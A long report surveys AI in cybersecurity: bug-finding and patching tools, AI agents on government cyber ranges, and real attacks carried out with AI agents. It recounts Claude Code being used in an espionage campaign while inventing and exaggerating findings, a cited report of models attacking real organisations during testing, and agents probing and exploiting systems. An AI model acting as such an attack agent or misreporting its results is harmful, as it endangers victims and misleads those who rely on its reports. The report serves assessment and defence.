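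The team also failed to find the SQLite flaw by fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time. This is only limited evidence for the agent's advantage. One of SQLite's usual fuzzing harnesses left out the feature that contained the flaw, and another used an older version of the function that didn't have it. The fuzzer the team used was also poorly suited to database queries, because it mostly produces text that SQLite rejects at once. The team thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep.

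### A flaw that attackers reportedly knew

In July 2025 Google reported another flaw in SQLite, listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known about the flaw and were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to stop a real attempt to exploit a flaw.

Two days later, Joyce (2025) added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google's threat intelligence group had learned that attackers intended to use a flaw in SQLite, and that Big Sleep had helped to identify it. A person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Big Sleep therefore seems to have had some idea of which versions to examine, and a much narrower search than in 2024.

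The flaw let a query contain more terms of a certain kind than SQLite had columns for, which corrupted memory. SQLite's developers released a fix in late June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Google has not said who the attackers were, how it knew their plans or what information it gave to Big Sleep, and it refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details.

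SecurityWeek also knew of no public report of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, and CISA's incomplete catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none. The most important part of the story, that attackers already had the flaw, therefore depends on Google's word. The lack of reports doesn't contradict Google, since an attack that never happened would leave no trace.

If Google is right, attackers would otherwise have found and used this flaw, so fixing it meets Mosk's condition for a valuable repair. For most AI discoveries, there is no evidence that attackers would have done so. Joyce added that Google had not yet seen anything like an attack by an AI agent, so by its own account the company was using an agent against human attackers before it had seen attackers use one.

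### What the DARPA finalists did next

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge moved on to real software after the awards in August 2025. To earn a share of DARPA's extra $1.4 million, they had to find and fix flaws in important projects, with earnings capped at $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. When the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and the database Redis. In the final, their systems had found 25 real flaws.

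Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report how many flaws maintainers fixed. DARPA paid out $830,000, which equals $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws. If DARPA paid per flaw, all 83 may have met its conditions, including a fix. But the article describes $10,000 as the limit for a project, so the match could be a coincidence.

The teams had to change their systems before anyone outside the contest could use them, because the originals produced data for a scoring program, not reports that maintainers could read. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because manufacturers usually supply it only in compiled form. The company says this work, done with the US health department, has led to many fixes.

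Other organisations were harder to persuade. Theori, which now sells its system under the name Xint, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how such a system would fit into their networks. Others thought their own security staff were enough, and some wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, called red tape the biggest obstacle so far.

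### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender writes fixes for software flaws as well as reporting them. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced it in *Introducing CodeMender* on 6 October 2025. By then, six months into development, Google had added 72 of the tool's security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code.

The agent uses a debugger and a code browser to find the cause of a flaw, then writes and tests a fix. A second language model compares the old code with the new to check whether the fix broke anything. If it finds a problem, the agent tries again. In one example, the crash pointed to a memory overflow, but the underlying mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in a file. A patch at the point of the crash would have left that mistake in place, much as the badge program's patch checks for a V or an S but still accepts an overlong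 name.

CodeMender can also strengthen code with no known flaws. Google used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, to add notes specifying how much data each piece of memory can hold. The compiler uses these notes to insert length checks. In the badge program, a note that the space holds 20 letters would have made the original mistake harmless. In 2023, an attacker used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the victims clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the notes would have made this flaw, and most others like it in the same code, impossible to exploit.

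Google has not said how many of the 72 fixes removed a flaw and how many strengthened code in advance. Its researchers also read every patch before sending it to a project. This is a sensible precaution, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts rejected more than a third of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. But it means the 72 fixes came from both an AI tool and Google security researchers, and Google has not said how many patches the researchers threw out.

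On 21 July 2026, Google widened access to CodeMender by offering it to business customers, whose own developers approve each patch (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Eight days later, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz had found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but maintainers had to repair them themselves. Now, when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, CodeMender can attach a patch to the report.

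Google engineers also review these patches, at least while the service is in testing. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code. The July announcements don't include a newer count of accepted fixes, so the latest published total is still 72.

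### Aardvark, later Codex Security

OpenAI began a private test of its own tool, Aardvark, in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). Aardvark looks for flaws by reading code rather than by fuzzing. It first reads a whole project and describes what the project needs to protect and from whom. Then it checks each new change against that description, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated copy, and attaches a patch written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to apply it.

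OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the tool found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for that test, and a tool could reach 92% by flagging almost everything. Ten flaws that Aardvark found in open-source projects received CVE numbers, which is better evidence, but the announcement doesn't say how many of them Aardvark's own patches repaired.

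On 6 March 2026, OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and opened it to more customers. OpenAI said that during the test period, false alarms had fallen by more than half and the number of findings with overstated severity had fallen by more than 90%. Over the previous 30 days, the tool had examined 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 findings it rated critical and 10,561 it rated high-severity. Fourteen of the flaws it had found in open-source software had CVE numbers, including two that someone else had also reported. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, were already using the tool to find and patch flaws as part of their normal work.

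By 22 June 2026, Codex Security had examined more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had marked at least 500,000 others. OpenAI doesn't explain how that process works, so its count might include, for example, flaws that disappeared because a programmer deleted an old feature for other reasons.

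The figures show that thousands of projects were using AI to look for flaws by mid-2026, but even the 70,000 is not a count of AI repairs. Some findings may be minor, and a developer who accepts one may write the patch without AI. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the main difficulty had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

OpenAI therefore started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, a programme that pays security researchers to check AI findings and patches before maintainers see them. In its first five-day sprint, the researchers collected hundreds of issues for review, and projects accepted dozens of patches. Many projects need this help. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

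### Useful reports, false reports and the work of checking

The curl project, whose data-transfer program is installed about 30 billion times, has documented its experience with AI bug-finding more fully than most. At first, AI mostly wasted its maintainers' time. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after nearly seven years because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. In the months before that, though, a tool from the security company AISLE had been producing good reports. AISLE counts 24 accepted changes to curl and five CVE numbers from its tool before the rewards ended.

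By about March 2026, detailed and mostly accurate reports had largely replaced the worthless ones, but the workload had increased. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, or more than one a day. For each report, the team has to test the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find when the bug was introduced, publish an explanation and keep in touch with whoever reported it. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this work.

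Over the previous eight to ten months, curl's use of three AI tools (AISLE's, Codex Security and ZeroPath) had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than earlier code analysers and warns that projects that don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

The maintainers still had to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (2026) counts one confirmed vulnerability among seven reports. In May, an analysis with Claude Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one, a low-severity flaw. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer delivered 22 issues after spending a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (2026). One of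 those became a confirmed vulnerability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a better yield from an early batch of reports by Anthropic.

| Batch, 2026 | Items reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Anthropic's reports, over two weeks | 112 | 22 |
| curl, all reports, one week in April | 7 | 1 |
| curl, Mythos Preview analysis, May | 5 | 1 |
| curl, Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |

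The batches aren't strictly comparable, because the 22 items in June included issues of varying severity, while the five in May were all supposed to be vulnerabilities. Some of the other reports still described real bugs. Of the four the curl team rejected in May, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was a real bug with no security impact. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from Anthropic's batch, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most of the reports were therefore useful, although only a fifth described security flaws.

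The number of confirmed flaws also grew. By May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in almost three decades. The June release fixed another 18, one of them 25 years old, and AISLE had found six of the 18, according to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. Stenberg (2026) reports that the next release fixed nine and that the maintainers had 22 more ready for October. That makes 49 in three releases, about a quarter as many as in the project's earlier history. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could recover from the workload.

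### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla had tried using language models such as GPT-4 to check its code years earlier, but they raised too many false alarms. Anthropic's reports changed this because each included a short test case that Mozilla's engineers could run to see the problem for themselves. Claude found the first flaw in the batch in about 20 minutes. People at Anthropic checked the flaw and Claude's proposed patch before sending them on, according to SC Media. After seeing the first results, Mozilla told Anthropic to send further reports in bulk without checking them by hand.

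Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It runs many copies of a model at once, points each at a particular file, and has it write and run a test for every suspected flaw. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the results to engineers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox releases fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

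Mozilla attributes 271 of the month's 423 bugs to Mythos Preview, all in a single release, and 41 to people outside the company. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with AI. So AI found roughly 345 of the bugs, or about four in five, not counting any that outside reporters found with AI.

Monthly totals may not stay this high, because Mozilla was partly clearing a backlog that included bugs 15 or 20 years old. A single bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages in a restricted process and an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get out. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, but it bases that rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use the bug.

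More than 100 people contributed code to fix these flaws, and others sorted reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months. Its figures are strong evidence that AI can find many flaws in one of the world's most carefully tested programs, but they show little about how well AI can fix them.

### When each ability reached field use and scale

AI bug-finding reached field use in October 2024, when AI found its first flaw in SQLite, if a flaw in unreleased code counts. If the flaw must be in software people were already running, the SQLite fix of June 2025 is a safe date. Use at scale came in spring 2026. By then, curl and Firefox were routinely relying on AI and fixing far more flaws than in earlier years. By June, OpenAI's tool was examining tens of thousands of codebases.

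AI patching reached field use in October 2025, when Google announced the 72 accepted patches, about a year after AI bug-finding did. However, the third stage requires fixes for previously unknown flaws, and some of the 72 may only have strengthened code. If none of them qualify, the vLLM developers' use of Codex Security puts the date at March 2026 at the latest. In every documented case, a person approved the patch before it went into the software.

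No good evidence yet shows that AI fixes flaws at scale. OpenAI's hundreds of thousands of fixed findings are the closest thing to it, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the fixes an AI wrote. The OSS-Fuzz service could settle the question because maintainers accept or reject each of its patches, but it started only in late July 2026 and Google has published no results from it.

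## When could AI agents take over a test network?

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois announced that AI agents could hack websites without human help. Their agents exploited single flaws on small test sites. No model completed a simulated attack on a whole company network until April 2026. By the end of November 2026, two newer models had taken over a better-protected network in every completed run.

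### The claims of 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, against 15 flaws in isolated websites built for the study. The agent had a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about attacks on websites. The researchers gave it a goal, such as stealing users' private data, and 10 minutes to reach it, but did not tell it which flaw each site contained. They ran five attempts per flaw and counted a flaw as exploited if any attempt worked, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

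GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%) when given five attempts at each, although only 43% of its individual attempts worked. If all the flaws had been equally hard, it would have exploited about 94% of them (1 − 0.57⁵), but it failed all five attempts on four flaws. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one flaw, and eight open-weight models exploited none.

The agent did much worse on the open internet. The researchers picked about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected, and GPT-4 found a flaw in one of them, which held no personal information. They estimated the cost of an attack at $9.81 by dividing the average cost of a run, $4.19, by the success rate on the test sites. But every test site contained a flaw, so the estimate leaves out the cost of searching sites that have none. At the same cost per run, trying each of the 50 real sites once would have cost about $210 for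 a single flaw.

In April 2024 the group tested agents on 15 known flaws, most of them in open-source software, which it reproduced on isolated machines (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). When the agent could read a public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one of them. The agent could also search the web, where other people may have explained how to exploit the same flaws, so the higher score may overstate its own skill.

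Two months later, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap by dividing the work among several agents. One agent explored a website and decided what to try on which page. A second passed each job to one of six others, most of which specialised in one kind of flaw. Without descriptions of the flaws, the team exploited 42% of 14 website flaws within five attempts, about twice the rate of a single agent. When the researchers removed the planning structure and called the specialists at random, the success rate fell to a sixth.

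The title's use of "zero-day" is misleading. *AutoPentest* (2025), a later paper on agents for security testing, points out that the term usually means a flaw the public doesn't know about. All 14 flaws were already in the public catalogue, but the researchers chose ones disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended and stopped the agents from looking them up, so the agents had no description of them. *AutoPentest* also gives the success rate as 53% on 15 flaws, while the revised paper by Zhu and colleagues gives it as 42% on 14.

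| GPT-4 tests, 2024 | Description of the flaw? | Flaws | Beaten within five attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, test websites | No | 15 | 73% | 43% |
| April, known flaws | Yes | 15 | 87% | 40% |
| April, known flaws | No | 15 | 7% | not given |
| June, team of agents | No | 14 | 42% | 18% |

These papers contain the earliest claims that AI attackers had arrived. They show that a general-purpose model could exploit some real flaws for a few dollars. In the first two studies, the code around the model was under 100 lines. But each test ended as soon as the agent had exploited one flaw, so none of these 2024 studies counts as even a first demonstration of an intrusion. On the conference centre's server, such an agent would get no further than the staff pages. DARPA's machines had also written working exploits in 2016, though for artificial programs.

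### How a cyber range keeps score

A model's score on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, is the number of steps it completes. If the attack on the conference centre were a five-step range, an agent would score 3 out of 5 for getting into the server, exploring the network and finding the password, even if it couldn't use the password to log in. The model gets feedback on whether it has finished the whole task, but not on partial progress.

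Tests on a range measure the average number of steps an agent completes and the number of times it completes them all. Agents with the same average can differ widely in full completions. On a 32-step range, an agent that always stops at step 16 averages 16 steps and never takes over the network. An agent that finishes half its attempts and completes no steps in the others has the same average, but is far more dangerous.

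The score also depends on how long the model may keep working. AISI limits this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For this range, the limit is 100 million tokens per attempt, including everything the model reads, writes and reasons through, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that newer models tend to benefit more from high limits, so a test with a low limit can increasingly understate what the best models can do.

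The first figures for the range come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. AISI's later posts give more recent figures.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
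|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | not given | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to 16 when given ten times as many tokens, so an attacker can get further with the same model by paying for more tokens. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so even its April score may understate what it can do.

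Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three complete attacks, so the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway. The later version's six completions may partly reflect luck. If a model's success rate were always 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it and got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers. The later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release.

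AISI has published two estimates of how long a person would need for The Last Ones. Folkerts and colleagues give 14 hours, and the April post gives 20 without explaining the difference. Neither figure comes from timing people who completed the range, so the six-hour gap deserves little weight. The step counts and completions don't depend on either estimate.

The first demonstration of a full attack on a test network, the first stage on the four-stage scale, came in April 2026, almost ten years after DARPA's machines first found and fixed flaws automatically. It did not show that an agent could break in from outside, because AISI's ranges assume that the attacker already has initial access to the network. An agent that completes a range has shown that it can explore the network, steal passwords and spread.

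### Time horizons

The number of steps completed on one network is an awkward measure of progress over several years, because old models complete almost none of them and new ones complete them all. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length means the time a human expert would need, and the model may take much more or less.

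A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and 50% of those that take an hour, its time horizon is 16 minutes at 80% success and one hour at 50%. AISI mainly uses the 80% level, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at that level.

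AISI then fits a curve to the best models over time and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the horizon after *t* months is

starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over one year, the difference is considerable:

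- with a doubling time of 8 months, 16 minutes becomes 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes;
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it becomes 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes.

Progress soon outpaced even the faster rate. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours, a 30-fold increase or almost five doublings, would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI's tests contain six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. The tests no longer had tasks long enough to show where either model would start to fail, and AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

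The February estimate is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

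AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the range. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons are therefore deliberately low and are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker could do.

Time horizons also measure something narrower than an intrusion, because each task is self-contained and tests a skill such as working out what a compiled program does. Mythos Preview never failed on the eight-hour tasks, yet its later version failed to complete The Last Ones in four of ten attempts. *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular's description of its test, also reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

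### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

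| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fair comparison would be with the time a human team takes to attack the same network. Some news coverage instead compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range, which is a different job from attacking it.

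Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thought the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The jump from no successes to a perfect score may therefore exaggerate the difference between the models.

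AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models formed ideas about the network's weaknesses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. A model could succeed on The Last Ones by recognising a planted weakness, but on Zero Energy it had to discover a route that the designers had not intended and the expert reviewers had not removed.

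However, AISI made the task easier by mistake, because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords or other login details, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. In the conference centre, this would be like starting on a computer in the back office instead of on the public page where visitors type their names. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

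AISI also turned off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026, before its release. OpenAI later released the model with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity requests and extra checks on customers who want fewer limits. The results therefore show what the model can do without safeguards, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get it to do. The models had no internet access, so they could not reach outsiders. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models had attacked real people and organisations in earlier AISI tests.

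AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High".

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

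| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned these levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and its predictions were not very accurate. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the "easy" challenges than on the "medium" or "hard" ones. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is therefore more informative than the results for each level. Still, neither model succeeded on any elite challenge, which suggests that some real systems were beyond both.

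During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database system, and the model wrote an exploit that could run commands on the server. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser. Like Firefox, that browser normally has a restricted process that forces an attacker to find a second flaw, but Irregular had turned it off. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the organisations responsible.

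CyScenarioBench is closer to a cyber range. It has ten long scenarios in which the model must plan an attack, carry it through several stages and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so its 59% result on Irregular's scenarios shows the risk of judging reliability from one network. The model met the standard for the second stage of maturity, reliability, on Zero Energy but not across Irregular's scenarios. Irregular's results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster and cheaper on Zero Energy and may be more dependable elsewhere too. For now, the second stage can be dated to November 2026, but only for one network and an attacker who starts inside it.

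Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had sound security controls, but nobody was defending it.

### What the ranges leave out

An intruder in a real company may have to avoid people as well as software. An administrator might notice someone logging in to the accounts computer at three in the morning and disconnect it. AISI's April ranges had no such defender, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated security controls but still had no team watching the network and responding, so it can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once someone had noticed it.

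An agent with a perfect score on an undefended network could still fail often on a defended one, because even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent performs all 32 steps of The Last Ones perfectly, but each step has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. The agent would reach the end 52% of the time (0.98³²). With a 5% chance per step, that falls to 19%. The 2% and 5% figures are invented, and real steps aren't equally likely to alert a defender. Defenders may also respond too late, since the fastest run on Zero Energy lasted little more than five hours.

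Irregular's third set of tests offers some direct evidence about detection. Its 22 short challenges cover simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion, or avoiding security measures. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% in network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. The evasion challenges are too few and too short to establish how well the model would hide from a security team, but the results are a reason not to assume that stealth improves as fast as other skills.

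Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that these differences could make an attack easier or harder. A small network takes less time to explore but offers fewer ways in. For example, Zero Energy has no employees for an attacker to trick into revealing a password.

Previous break-ins can help attackers too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the American research institute RAND, describes a test in which one AI model saved time and money by using another model's progress on the same system. A company that removes an intruder but leaves the intruder's changes in place could be cheaper to attack the next time. A test network that starts every run from a clean copy would not capture this effect. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly all the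 tests in which no one is actively defending the vulnerable systems.

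## When did AI agents begin breaking into real organisations?

The first documented campaign in which AI agents broke into real organisations dates from September 2025, seven months before any model completed AISI's 32-step range, which tests whether a model can take over a network. Attackers could use agents that early because people still chose the targets, approved the riskiest steps and checked the results. By November 2026, government agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Britain were reporting attacks by agents.

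### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

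Members of the group picked the targets, and Claude did most of the work. If they had chosen the conference centre, Claude would have explored the server, found the badge flaw and written an exploit, then waited for permission to use it. It would have needed permission again before trying the administrator's password on other computers. At the end, a person would have decided which payment records to keep.

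In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work overall. That figure is a better measure of the labour the group saved than of Claude's independence, because a person who spends five minutes approving an attack does little of the work but makes one of the most important decisions.

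Claude also slowed the group down by often exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though attackers can automate some of the checking, such as testing whether stolen passwords work.

Sceptics doubted both the evidence and the novelty of the campaign. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80–90% estimate on trust. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells the kind of AI that it advised security teams to adopt in response. However, it disclosed Claude's errors and the small number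 of successes, which a company trying to exaggerate its model's power would have had reason to leave out.

The doubts about novelty arise because, by Anthropic's own account, the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security-testing programs and mainly built the software that connected them to Claude. Security testers had automated such programs long before language models existed. But an ordinary script follows steps that its programmer wrote in advance, while Claude chose many of its next steps based on what it had just found. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign used familiar hacking methods with a new degree of autonomy.

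### Two attackers with more freedom

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to StepSecurity, a company that protects software projects, the targets included projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account ran its own code on the systems of five projects and stole credentials that allow changes to a project.

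The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. A person could have written that description, so it is weak evidence of autonomy. Nobody can tell from the profile alone who set the agent's goals or how often they stepped in.

The attacks were easy to discover because they left proposed code changes on public pages. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who work at Datadog, found malicious contributions in two of the company's public projects. Datadog already had a system for spotting such attempts among the nearly 10,000 proposed changes it receives each week.

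The evidence about a lone operator in Zhuhai, China, is much better. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of an attack session on 7 May 2026. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Unit 42 found no instructions from the operator after the initial task.

The agent began with a known flaw in one program and found 84 installations of it online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then dropped this program as a poor target, surveyed ten product families and picked a more popular program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them and checked roughly 40. Three had vulnerable versions, but none had the settings the exploit needed. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 others without success.

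This agent acted more independently than Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, because it chose its own targets and changed its plan after a failure. But it didn't break into anything. The operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The session is evidence of autonomous target selection and little else. Different settings would have let the agent in, but it never got in, so it didn't show that it could explore a network, spread through it or steal data. Unit 42 nonetheless concludes that the operator had a working end-to-end autonomous attack capability and that the agent failed only narrowly.

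Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent, when told to start a file server, mistakenly exposed the operator's entire home folder to the internet. The folder contained access keys, target lists and the session logs. The operator had deleted a list of systems attacked in bulk, so Unit 42 doesn't know the total number of victims.

### Anthropic's later cases

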